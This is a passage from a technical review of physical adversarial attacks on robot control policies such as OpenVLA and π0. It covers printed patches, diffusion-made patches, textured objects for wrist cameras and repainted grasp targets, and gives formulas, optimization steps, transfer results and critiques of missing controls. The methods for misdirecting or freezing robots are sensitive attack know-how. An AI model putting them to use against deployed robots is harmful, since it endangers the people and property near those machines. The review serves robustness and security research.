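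Patches also work better when the attacker has full knowledge of the fine-tuned encoder. Patches built on OpenVLA's public base model caused the fine-tuned versions to fail in about 75% of rollouts, compared with 100% for patches built on the fine-tuned versions themselves.

Taowen Wang and colleagues noticed that their patches resemble the joints of a robot arm, and Xu and colleagues noticed the same about theirs. Xu and colleagues propose that the encoders overfit to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training image from a fixed camera. If so, the patch might act as a false arm. The resemblance is only a visual impression so far. Neither team tested an ordinary photograph of a robot joint as a control, the way Brown and colleagues tested a picture of a toaster.

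### Making the patch look ordinary

DURA, the method Han and colleagues used to freeze and release a Franka arm, makes patches with an image-generating diffusion model. These patches look more like ordinary pictures, whereas a brightly coloured square of noise on a workbench might attract attention.

It starts from a harmless image, compresses it into the diffusion model's internal representation and adds noise until the image is about half destroyed. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 200 steps, while the attack nudges each step toward an image that produces the desired robot action. At step $t$,

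$$z_t^{\text{mix}}=0.8\,z_t^{\text{adv}}+0.2\,z_t^{\text{clean}},\qquad z_{t-1}^{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{Denoise}\big(z_t^{\text{mix}}\big)-s\,g_t.$$

$z_t^{\text{adv}}$ is the patch in progress, and $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ is the same stage of an undisturbed run from the harmless image. Mixing in the clean version keeps the patch recognizable. The vector $g_t$ points in the direction that moves the robot's action away from the target, and $s$ sets how far each step moves in the opposite direction.

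With white-box access, $g_t$ is an ordinary gradient. Without it, DURA estimates $g_t$ from the robot's actions alone. It creates $Q$ noisy variants of the current patch, pastes each into a set of camera frames, and records how far the policy's actions are from the target. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$g_t\propto\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big(\mathcal{L}^{(q)}-b\big)\,\epsilon_q,$$

where $\epsilon_q$ is the noise added to variant $q$, $\mathcal{L}^{(q)}$ is its loss, and $b$ is a reference value such as the average loss. Noise that made the loss worse than the reference gets a positive weight, and the update then moves the patch the other way.

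| Failure rate on LIBERO | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, actions only | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. For OpenVLA, the table shows patches made on simulated data. Those made on BridgeData V2 reached 79.3% from actions alone and 100% with white-box access, again in simulation.

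A natural appearance does not visibly weaken the attack when the attacker has the weights, although most white-box attacks on OpenVLA are already near 100%, so the comparison could hide a small loss. Without the weights, the attack is about 14 to 21 percentage points weaker on OpenVLA. It also needs many queries. In a separate test, the failure rate under DURA was 49% with 128 queries per update, and it took 2,048 per update to reach 100%. At five predictions a second, the default total of about 205,000 queries would take more than 11 hours. The attacker must also be able to send the policy altered images, so standing next to the robot is not enough.

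The harmless picture is a valuable control because it raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points without any optimization. An existing query-based method that Han and colleagues adapted for comparison did little better, with a failure rate of 42.3%.

A second measure supports the claim that DURA steers the policy. OpenVLA's actions matched the attacker's target in 82.0% of steps under the white-box attack and 67.3% under the actions-only attack, compared with 25.0% with no patch. Han and colleagues take this as proof that the patch's content, rather than its presence, causes the freezing, but showing that would require using the harmless picture as the baseline instead of no patch. They also judge naturalness by six automatic image measures, which don't show whether a person would notice the patch.

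### Comparing the robot tests

Later attackers have tried to close the gap between screen and paper. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attack VLAs that write out intermediate reasoning before they act, with a patch that could pass for a tablecloth. They model perspective with a homography, a 3-by-3 matrix $H$ that maps a point $(u,v)$ on the patch to a point $(x,y)$ in the image:

$$\lambda\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}=H\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

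Dividing by $\lambda$, which varies across the patch, makes the far edge look shorter than the near one. If the camera and patch are both fixed, $H$ stays constant, so the attacker can measure it once. With a wrist camera, $H$ would change whenever the arm moved.

Huang and colleagues also train a small network to predict how printing and photographing change the patch's colours. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* models these changes for TRACO, the attack that made an SO-101 arm take a watch instead of a toy bee, by fitting a cubic polynomial to a photograph of a printed colour chart. It also adds random brightness changes, because the fit is exact only for the lighting in that photograph.

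*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a smaller robot test of UPA-RFAS, a universal patch built without access to the attacked model. The robot attempted three tasks three times each, with the patch in different positions, and failed every time. With only nine runs, the true failure rate could be as low as about 66%.

| Attack | Robot | View of the patch | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
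| UADA | UR10e | Fixed shoulder-height webcam | 100 | 43% failed |
| 30–40-frame attack | ROKAE ER7 Pro | Fixed overhead camera, 18 cm patch facing it | 50 per task and condition | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| DURA | Franka | One fixed camera | One task, no rate reported | Arm froze while the patch was in view |
| TRACO | SO-101 | Patch on the wall | 15 per condition | Took the wrong object in 8 of 15 |
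| UPA-RFAS | Not named | Several patch positions | 9 | All failed |

Neither the two Wang teams' real-robot tests nor those of DURA and TRACO included a random patch. In simulation, random patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 points in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests and by about 21 in Xu and colleagues'. Patch position may explain the difference, since the first team avoided covering objects and the second says its patches may sometimes have covered them. A 21-point loss would account for less than half of the drop on the ROKAE arm but about half of the 43% on the UR10e, so the omission matters more for the UR10e result.

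DURA's on-and-off demonstration shows that the arm froze because something was in view, but not that the patch's pattern mattered. The lack of a random-patch control is least serious for TRACO, because a random patch is unlikely to make a robot carry out a specific different task. In LIBERO, random patches never caused this in any of the five models tested.

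## A textured object for a moving wrist camera

The patch that disrupted the ROKAE arm directly faced a fixed overhead camera, but a wrist camera's view changes as the arm moves. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, argued that flat patterns work poorly under this motion. They instead optimized the surface of a three-dimensional object, a mustard bottle that has no role in the task, whereas other attackers repaint the object the robot must grasp. The bottle's pattern is meant to draw the gripper away from the soup can that the policy has learned to reach.

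### How angle and distance shrink a patch

Suppose a small flat patch of area $a$ lies at distance $r$ from the camera, tilted by an angle $\varphi$ from a face-on view. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, the patch covers roughly

$$A_{\text{patch}}\approx\frac{f^2\,a\cos\varphi}{r^2}$$

pixels. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so at that angle about a third of the face-on area remains. Moving the camera from 80 cm to 25 cm enlarges the patch by $(80/25)^2$, or about tenfold. With images 224 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, a 6 cm square seen face-on would be about 8 pixels wide at 80 cm and 27 pixels wide at 25 cm. A reach that starts with a 70-degree view at 80 cm and ends face-on at 25 cm would enlarge the patch thirtyfold. Chen and colleagues had trained their patches against Diffusion Policy at a single scale.

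A solid object depends less on the angle. An upright cylinder of diameter $d$ and height $h$, seen at an angle $\varphi$ from vertical, covers about

$$A_{\text{cylinder}}\approx\frac{f^2}{r^2}\left(\frac{\pi d^2}{4}\cos\varphi+d\,h\sin\varphi\right)$$

pixels. As the top shrinks from view, more of the side appears. If the cylinder is twice as tall as it is wide, it covers 2.7 times as many pixels from 70 degrees as from directly above.

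A textured object is harder to optimize than a flat patch because the camera sees only one side at a time, so every side has to fool the policy. Athalye and colleagues found a similar gap when attacking image classifiers. In simulation, the classifier gave the attacker's label to their flat images in 96.4% of random views and to their textured 3D models in 83.4%, though the two tests used different ranges of views.

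Viewing angle can weaken a printed patch far more than the cosine suggests. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed them from many positions. From less than a metre away, an image classifier gave the attacker's label in 62.6% of photographs taken within 15 degrees, 30.2% between 15 and 45 degrees, and 0.2% beyond 45 degrees. When they pasted the patches into images digitally and warped them to match each camera position, the success rate beyond 45 degrees was 59.9%. Wrist cameras mostly work at these short distances, so a test with pasted patches could badly overstate the danger.

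Between 1 and 3 metres, however, the printed patches still worked in 66.9% of photographs taken at angles beyond 45 degrees. The area formula predicts the same proportional loss at every distance, so it cannot explain both results. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) predicts that patches will work best face-on, but it also reports that some of their effect survived at extreme angles.

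### Optimizing the bottle's surface

Lee and colleagues had full access to the policy they attacked. It was a small network with a ResNet-18 encoder, trained by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated gripper that floats without an arm. One update of the bottle's texture works as follows:

1. Choose starting positions 25 to 80 cm from the bottle from which the unattacked policy reaches the can.
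2. Run the policy for ten steps in four scenes, with the current texture on the bottle, and record the gripper's position relative to the bottle.
3. Render the camera view at each recorded position so that gradients can reach the texture.
4. Measure how far each resulting action is from a movement toward the bottle.
5. Average the gradients, scale the result to a fixed length, and change the texture accordingly.

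The full optimization repeats this 10,000 times and takes about five hours on one graphics processor.

The training views therefore change as the texture improves, whereas ordinary EOT draws them from a fixed range. The attackers hold the recorded positions fixed when computing the gradient, so they don't need to differentiate through the simulator's physics.

They still need to differentiate through the picture. The simulator's own renderer provides no gradients, so they render the bottle a second time with a differentiable renderer and combine the two images:

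$$I_{\text{adv}}=(1-M)\odot I_{\text{sim}}+M\odot I_{\text{diff}}.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 on the bottle's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The differentiable renderer only has to draw the bottle, because nothing else in the scene changes.

The final tests use the simulator's renderer throughout, so the attack has to survive a change of renderer, which can be substantial. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized an adversarial tablecloth with a similar technique and compared the two renderers on a plain cloth. Switching renderers alone changed the attacked model's internal features by 8.6% to 25.7%.

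The main loss compares each action with a movement toward the bottle:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pose}}=\left(1-\frac{v_{\text{grip}}\cdot v_{\text{target}}}{\|v_{\text{grip}}\|\,\|v_{\text{target}}\|}\right)+0.1\,\big\|p_{\text{adv}}-p_{\text{next}}\big\|.$$

Here $p_{\text{next}}$ is the position the action would move the gripper to, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the bottle's position. $v_{\text{grip}}$ is the direction the gripper would then point, and $v_{\text{target}}$ is the direction from $p_{\text{next}}$ to the bottle. The first term is zero when the gripper points straight at the bottle, and the second is zero when the gripper reaches it.

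The desired action therefore depends on where the bottle is. A TAKO patch for "left" pushes the robot left wherever it is, so a person has to correct its course. With the bottle, the attacked policy can make those corrections without a person's help, because each new image shows the bottle from the robot's current position.

A second loss acts on the image regions that most influence the policy. If $F_k$ is channel $k$ of the encoder's feature map, with height $H$ and width $W$, then

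$$w_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\|a\|}{\partial F_k(i,j)},\qquad S=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kF_k\Big).$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly the channel affects the size of the action $a$. The saliency map $S$ is then high in regions that increase it. The attackers minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{saliency}}=-\bar S_{\text{bottle}}+\bar S_{\text{can}},$$

where the bars denote averages over each object's pixels. They add this to the pose loss with a weight of 0.01 and use PCGrad to remove conflicts between the two gradients.

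### Comparing the bottle with a flat patch

For a flat baseline, Lee and colleagues optimized the top of a thin box with the same renderer, losses and rollouts. This is a fairer comparison than a patch pasted onto images, because the baseline's training also included perspective. The table shows how often the gripper reached the attacker's object and how often it missed the can.

| Viewing angle | Patch: reached | Patch: missed can | Bottle: reached | Bottle: missed can |
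|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The two work about equally well face-on, where a 5-point difference could be chance even with the stated 500 rollouts per setting. At viewing angles beyond 70 degrees, the bottle attracts the gripper about three times as often.

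Area explains only part of this. At 45 degrees, a flat patch keeps 71% of its face-on area, but in the 40–50° range it redirects the gripper only 42% as often as it does face-on. Foreshortening also squeezes the pattern in one direction, which may damage it more than shrinking it evenly would. The bottle also loses more than half its effect between the smallest and largest angles, although an upright bottle would cover more pixels from the side. Something other than size must limit its effect there. Perhaps the side views are harder to optimize, or other objects block them.

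The patch's results at steep angles are harder to interpret. In the last row, about a third of rollouts missed the can without reaching the patch. The pattern may have confused the policy without attracting it, or the box itself may have interfered. Tests with a blank box and an ordinary mustard bottle would have separated these effects, but the comparison includes neither.

### From far views to near ones

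A texture that works at one distance may fail at another because the camera captures fine detail only when it is close. From farther away, it captures only broad areas of colour.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), designed patterns to hide people from detectors at distances of 3.5 to 41 metres. They found that near and far views can need different broad shapes, so improving a pattern at one distance can undo progress at the other. They solved this by training mostly on distant views first, then mostly on near ones, and penalising changes to the broad shapes in the second stage.

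Their average success rate rose from 22% to 65% when they simulated how air and camera hardware alter distant objects, and to 74% when they added the two-stage training and a related cropping method, so realistic image simulation contributed most of the gain. Simply tripling the range of random changes in colour and noise lowered success from 22% to 10%, and a tenfold increase lowered it to 8%.

Lee and colleagues use five stages. In each, a Beta distribution determines how often training starts at each distance:

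$$q(x)\propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}.$$

The variable $x$ runs from 0 for the nearest start to 1 for the farthest. The attackers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the distribution's peak, scaled to the range of 25 to 80 cm, moves from 74.5 cm to 63.5, 52.5, 41.5 and then 30.5 cm. The change is gradual because the distributions overlap, but no penalty prevents the broad shapes from being altered once near views dominate.

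The next table compares this schedule with alternatives. Each row averages 2,500 simulated rollouts, 500 for each of five ranges of starting distance.

| Training order and loss | Reached bottle | Missed can |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near, both losses | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| All distances mixed, both losses | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Near to far, both losses | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| Far to near, pose loss only | 78.1% | 79.4% |
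| Far to near, saliency loss only | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Far to near, untargeted loss | 0.04% | 15.2% |

Results differ by 13 percentage points between the far-to-near and near-to-far training schedules. The near-to-far schedule ended with distant views, which blurred the detail learned earlier. These differences are too large to come from rollout sampling, but Lee and colleagues report no repeated optimizations, and two textures trained the same way might also differ by several points.

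Adding saliency guidance to the pose loss improves the result by only 2.3 points, about the most that chance could produce. But a texture optimized only to attract the policy's attention brought the gripper to the bottle in 73.8% of rollouts, although that loss has no term for direction. The policy has learned only to approach one object, so attending to the bottle may be nearly the same as moving toward it. A policy that has to pick something up and put it elsewhere might not respond so simply.

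The results by distance don't fit the area formula. The full attack succeeded in 61.6% of rollouts that started 25–36 cm from the bottle and in 97.4% of those that started 69–80 cm away. The texture changed individual movements more in the near group (0.53 against 0.35 on the paper's scale), so a weaker disturbance doesn't explain the lower success rate there. A nearby bottle may leave the frame after a smaller turn of the wrist, and the gripper has less distance in which to correct its course.

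### Keeping the pattern in view

With the untargeted loss, the robot missed the can in only 15.2% of rollouts, against 81.8% with the targeted one. The untargeted loss pushes the action $a$ away from the action $a_{\text{clean}}$ that the policy would take on a normal image, and lowers the can's saliency:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}}=-\|a-a_{\text{clean}}\|^2+0.01\,\bar S_{\text{can}}.$$

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the camera's motion. The disturbance may turn the wrist in any direction, including away from the bottle. Once the bottle leaves the frame, the policy receives clean images again and goes back to reaching for the can. The targeted loss avoids this because moving toward the bottle keeps it in view and makes it look larger.

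Evidence from other attacks supports this account. DRIFT also uses an untargeted loss and makes nearly every task fail, but its patch sits on the gripper, so it cannot leave the wrist camera's view.

A second cause may be that the untargeted texture was weak even when visible. It changed the policy's movements by only 0.04 on average, less than a tenth of the 0.45 for the targeted texture, although it was trained to maximize this change. Frames without the bottle may also have lowered the average. Training suffers too when the camera loses sight of the bottle, because the remaining frames of the rollout provide no gradient. In addition, the policy computes the reference action $a_{\text{clean}}$ from the simulator's rendered image but computes $a$ from the combined image. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch weakened their tablecloth. Measuring the change in movement only on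 frames that show the bottle would help separate these explanations.

An earlier attack on visual tracking faced a similar loop. In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) designed posters to make a tracker lose a person who walks past. The tracker searches only near its last estimate, so each error changes where it looks next. A slight error in one frame is not enough, because the tracker may still roughly follow the person. Besides targeted and untargeted losses, they tried "guided" losses, which push one property of the output, such as the size of the predicted box, without prescribing its exact value.

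The tablecloth measures 60 by 40 cm and lies under the objects, so the robot can hardly do its task without the cloth in view. In one example from LIBERO, it fills 55.7% of the wrist camera's image but only 14.3% of the main camera's. Liu and colleagues optimized its pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using a loss that pushes the model's features in no particular direction away from those for a plain cloth. They then tested the same pattern on π0 and π0.5. The table gives average success across the four LIBERO suites, all in simulation.

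| Cloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Plain | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Random pattern | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial pattern | 13.3% | 49.0% |

The random patterns had the same strength as the adversarial one and nearly the same smoothness. π0 scored almost 20 points lower with them than with the plain cloth. That drop suggests roughly how much an unfamiliar pattern can contribute in experiments that lack this control, such as the one with the mustard bottle. The adversarial pattern does much more harm than the random ones.

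A further test shows how much the moving wrist camera matters. On the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of rollouts with the plain cloth in both views. Success fell to 88% when the adversarial cloth appeared only in the main camera's view, and to 75% when it appeared only in the wrist camera's view. With the adversarial cloth in both views, success fell to 34%, a drop nearly twice as large as the two separate drops combined.

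These results leave fewer reasons to use a three-dimensional object. The tablecloth is flat and was optimized with an untargeted loss, yet it works against a moving wrist camera because it is large and hard to keep out of view. Liu and colleagues also rotated, mirrored and shifted the pattern during training so that any visible part would have an effect. A solid object seems most useful to an attacker who wants something small or wants to send the robot to a particular place.

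### Other encoders, shapes and cameras

Lee and colleagues also tested the bottle on policies with encoders they had not optimized it for. It attracted the gripper in 71.2% of rollouts with a ResNet-34, 59.7% with a VGG16 and 56.7% with an Inception-v3, compared with 79.1% for the original ResNet-18. By contrast, DRIFT's patches rarely transferred between π0 and π0.5.

The bottle's test was easier because the goal of reaching for the can stayed the same when the encoder changed. An attacker without the robot's weights would need to know the task and train a similar policy for it. None of the four policies is a diffusion policy or a VLA, so the results provide little evidence about whether the bottle would work on those.

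The same method produced weaker attacks with more complicated shapes, reaching 60.0% with a dog figure and 63.2% with a duck. The attack reached 63.3% against a stereo pair of cameras. The policy still missed the can in 78.9% of the stereo rollouts, nearly as often as with one camera, so the second view mainly reduced how often the policy went to the wrong object.

### Tests on a Fetch robot

For the physical tests, Lee and colleagues printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and used a Fetch (a wheeled robot with one arm) with a camera mounted on its wrist. The robot had to reach the soup can in one setting and a cube-shaped object in the other. Each attack had 30 trials, covering five starting gripper positions and six object arrangements. They counted an object as reached if the gripper came within 10 cm of it and was closer to it than to anything else.

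| Condition | Goal is can: reached attacker's object | Goal is can: missed goal | Goal is cube: reached attacker's object | Goal is cube: missed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cube | 60% | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Adversarial cylinder | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Dim light, three settings | 50–53% | 67–70% | 47–50% | 60–63% |
| Bright light, two settings | 53–57% | 73% | 50–53% | 67% |
| Changing light | 37% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
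| Object moved during the run | 47% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 43% | 57% | 37% | 50% |

In simulation, the cube and cylinder attracted the gripper in 72% to 76% of rollouts. The rate was lower on the real robot, by 3 percentage points for the cylinder with the can as the goal and by up to 23 for the cube with the other goal. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to lighting, shadows and print quality.

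These are strong results for a moving camera, but 30 trials give only imprecise estimates. The measured 73% is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 86%, and the 53% with one between about 36% and 70%. The paper also doesn't report the real robot's success rate without an adversarial object, so some of the missed goals may be ordinary failures. Ordinary failure is a less likely explanation when the gripper reaches the attacker's object, though a blank cube might sometimes attract it when the goal is a cube. The adversarial cylinder worked just as well with a cube as the goal, which suggests that similar shape wasn't the main cause.

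The task also ends before the hard part of manipulation, so the robot does not have to close its gripper, lift anything or recover from a failed grasp. A gripper that comes within 10 cm of the wrong object has been misdirected, but the experiment doesn't show that the robot would pick the object up.

When someone moved the adversarial object during a run, the robot still reached it in 14 of 30 trials with the can as the goal and in 12 of 30 with the cube. This is what one would expect if the texture makes the policy aim at the object's current position, rather than merely pushing the arm in one direction.

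**Occlusion.** In the occlusion test, other objects hid 40% to 70% of the adversarial object, which still attracted the gripper in 13 and 11 of 30 trials. Training may have made the texture robust to this, because every view of a solid object already leaves out its far side. The paper doesn't break the results down by how much of the object was hidden. *One Patch, Many Policies* models occlusion more explicitly, by computing from scene depth which parts of a patch each camera can see.

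Steady dim or bright light made little difference. Across the five lighting settings, the gripper reached the attacker's object in roughly half the trials for both goals. One of these rates, printed as 50.33%, is impossible with 30 trials and is probably a misprint. The attackers had varied the lighting while optimizing the textures, which may explain why the rates changed so little.

Changing the light during the run with an LED monitor reduced the attack to 37% and 33%. The camera's automatic exposure, if it was switched on, could compensate for a steady lamp but might lag behind a flickering one. Changing light should also make the policy less reliable, yet the robot missed its goal less often than under steady light. It is hard to say how much of the remaining 50% failure rate the texture caused, because there were no trials under the same light without an adversarial object.

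Brightness doesn't have a consistent effect across vision systems. In simulation, dim light weakened the attack more than bright light did. It reduced how often the gripper reached the bottle from 79.1% to 67.8%, while bright light reduced it to 77.0%. The 2025 study *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found the opposite trend in phone photographs of 30 types of printed patch, where attacks weakened as the light grew stronger. Strong light can wash out a print's colours, while dim light adds noise to the image, so the best brightness for an attack probably depends on the camera and the pattern.

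## Repainting the object the robot must grasp

A mustard bottle that has no role in the task loses its influence once it leaves the wrist camera's view. The object the policy has to pick up is harder to ignore because it grows in the wrist image as the gripper approaches and moves with the hand after a successful grasp. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind DP-Attacker, therefore repaints that object instead of adding anything to the scene. The attacked objects include a black bowl, milk, tomato sauce and other things the robot handles in LIBERO.

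Repainting the object has an advantage over placing a patch elsewhere, because the instruction already refers to the object and a separate patch has to draw the policy's attention away from it. *DRIFT* measured this attention on one task, using a patch on the gripper. Without the patch, the word "bowl" in the instruction directed 1.7% of its attention in the wrist image to the spot where the patch would go. With the patch, that share rose to between 28% and 33%.

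Repainting the object makes the attack harder to prepare. The attacker must get hold of the object or replace it with a painted copy, and also needs a 3D model of its shape.

### A path for gradients around the simulator

LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that draws the scene but doesn't calculate how each pixel would change if a point on the bowl were slightly redder. Gradient methods such as PGD need that information.

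One way around the problem is to estimate the gradient by trial. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did this for a patterned ball, 3 cm in radius, that lies in the workspace. They ran the task with two slightly different versions of the pattern $P$ and compared the losses:

$$\nabla_P\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\mathcal{L}(P+c\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}.$$

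Here $\Delta$ assigns $+1$ or $-1$ at random to every colour value, $c$ is a small step, and $\Delta^{-1}$ inverts each entry. The method needs no access to the policy's weights. But it has to update 49,152 colour values using a single number from each comparison, and the optimization took about a week on an A100 graphics processor. The ball reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9% for π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA.

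Tex3D obtains real gradients by drawing the object a second time, as Lee and colleagues had done for their bottle a month earlier. At each time step $t$:

1. MuJoCo simulates the scene and renders it as an image $x_t^{\text{bg}}$.
2. Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer, draws only the target object with texture $T$, giving $x_t^{\text{fg}}(T)$.
3. The software pastes the second image over the first wherever the object is visible.
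4. The policy predicts an action from the result, and the gradient of the loss flows back to the texture.
5. The updated texture goes onto the object in MuJoCo before the next simulation step.

The third step combines the two images as Lee and colleagues did:

$$O_t=m_t\odot x_t^{\text{fg}}(T)+(1-m_t)\odot x_t^{\text{bg}},$$

where the mask $m_t$ marks the object's pixels. If the mask leaves out pixels where the gripper covers the object, the optimization also accounts for occlusion by the arm. The fifth step brings in the closed loop, because later frames come from a scene in which the altered object may already have led the arm astray.

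The second drawing has to match the first. For every corner point (vertex) $\tilde v$ of the object's surface mesh, Nvdiffrast computes the position in the camera's view as

$$v^{\text{clip}}_t=P_t\,V_t\,M_t\,\tilde v.$$

$M_t$ places the object in the room, $V_t$ converts room coordinates to camera coordinates, and $P_t$ applies perspective. The attackers copy all three from MuJoCo. They also copy the strength of the ambient and directional light and the object's reflectance.

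With the original texture, OpenVLA failed only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more often on these combined images than on MuJoCo's own, so the second renderer does little harm by itself. Under the full attack, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 88.1%. It fell to 76.8% when Chen and colleagues left out the lighting match and to 65.8% when they left out the geometric match. Drawing the whole scene in Nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 24.8 seconds per update instead of 7.2.

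### Weighting frames and smoothing the paint

A rollout lasts hundreds of frames, and most of them matter little. A small error while the arm crosses empty space is easy to correct, but the same error as the fingers close can lose the object. Chen and colleagues look for such moments in the images alone. A pretrained encoder turns each frame into a feature vector $f_t$, from which they compute how fast the features change and how abruptly that speed changes:

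$$v_t=\tfrac12\|f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\|,\qquad \alpha_t=|v_t-v_{t-1}|.$$

They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 over the rollout and take the larger one as the frame's score $s_t$. The weight is then

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(s_t/\kappa)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(s_{t'}/\kappa)},$$

and a smaller $\kappa$ concentrates the effort on fewer frames.

| Stage of a sample rollout | Step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.20 |
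| Reach | 50 | 0.37 |
| Grasp | 100 | 0.90 |
| Transfer | 150 | 0.32 |
| Put down | 195 | 0.20 |

These five values add up to about 2, but the weights in the formula add up to 1 over the whole rollout. The published numbers must therefore be on another scale, and the grasp may not count exactly 4.5 times as much as the start. Still, the weights peak where one would expect. Equal weights lowered OpenVLA's failure rate from 88.1% to 82.1%, and random weights to 73.7%.

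The untargeted attack maximizes the weighted change in the robot's actions,

$$\max_{c}\;\sum_t w_t\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\pi(O_{t,m}(c),\ell)-a^{\text{clean}}_{t,m}\big\|,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $a^{\text{clean}}_{t,m}$ is the action for the unpainted object, and $m$ runs over $M$ sampled viewpoints. The targeted version minimizes the distance to a sequence of actions that would take the gripper somewhere else.

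The variable $c$ lists one colour for each vertex of the mesh. Inside a triangle, the colour is a weighted average of the colours at its three corners, $\lambda_1c_1+\lambda_2c_2+\lambda_3c_3$, where the weights $\lambda$ depend on the position and add up to 1. A mesh has far fewer vertices than a texture image has pixels, so the colours can only vary smoothly. Chen and colleagues chose vertex colours because pixels optimised independently tend to form irregular patterns that overfit to one model and fail on others.

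Using per-vertex colours and accounting for time both make the attack more effective, especially against π0.5, the stronger policy. Replacing the per-vertex colours with an ordinary pixel texture lowered the failure rate from 88.1% to 82.9% for OpenVLA and from 69.3% to 58.3% for π0.5. Keeping the per-vertex colours but ignoring time lowered it to 75.5% and 51.2%, respectively. Even a texture optimized on a single frame made OpenVLA fail in 69.0% of rollouts.

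### Failure rates and what ordinary paint does

The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 50 trials per task.

| Model | Original object | Random noise on object | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 7.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

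(For OpenVLA-OFT with noise, the paper prints an average of 6.5%, but its four suite figures average 7.2%.)

Repainting an object can make it stop matching the instruction, as when "the black bowl" turns red, but this mismatch explains little of the damage. When Chen and colleagues tested plain green, red, yellow and blue objects, OpenVLA's failure rate rose by only 1.6 to 8.8 points, depending on colour and suite. The paint doesn't have to be garish either, since failure rates rose substantially even when no colour value could change by more than 16 levels out of 255.

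The targeted and untargeted attacks differ by at most 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues found a very large gap with their bottle and attributed it to the wrist camera turning away, which let the policy recover. The small gap here fits that explanation, because the painted object is back in view as soon as the policy recovers. OpenVLA also has only a fixed camera, which can't turn away.

Under the targeted attack, the predicted actions came within 0.018 of the attacker's target actions on average for OpenVLA and within 0.037 for π0.5. These figures measure single predictions, and we can't tell from a failed task whether the gripper ended up where the attacker wanted it.

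### Transfer between models

An attacker may not have the weights of the robot's policy. Chen and colleagues tested textures on models they had not used in the optimization.

| Optimized on | Tested on | Failure rate | Failure rate without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 66.7% | 4.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 73.7% | 24.1% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 54.8% | 2.8% |
| π0.5 | π0 | 60.6% | 4.6% |
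| OpenVLA | π0 | 39.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 32.1% | 2.8% |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 52.5% | 24.1% |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 42.7% | 4.7% |

A texture made to attack one model keeps most of its effect on other models in the same family. It loses about half its effect on models from another family, but the robot still fails at least a third of its tasks. DRIFT's gripper patches transferred far worse between π0 and π0.5. The textures may transfer better because they are smooth and because they are painted on the object the robot must grasp. The source and target models both have to find the bowl, so a texture that makes it hard to locate could hurt either of them, while a small patch on the gripper has to exploit some quirk of one network.

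### Against flat patches, on screen and on a Franka arm

Chen and colleagues compared their textures with flat patches like those earlier attackers had printed for a UR10e arm. The patches were stronger under the conditions they were optimized for, with a failure rate of 100%, but that rate dropped to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when objects were rotated. With the textures, the failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes of camera angle, object rotation and object position, for much the same geometric reasons as with the bottle.

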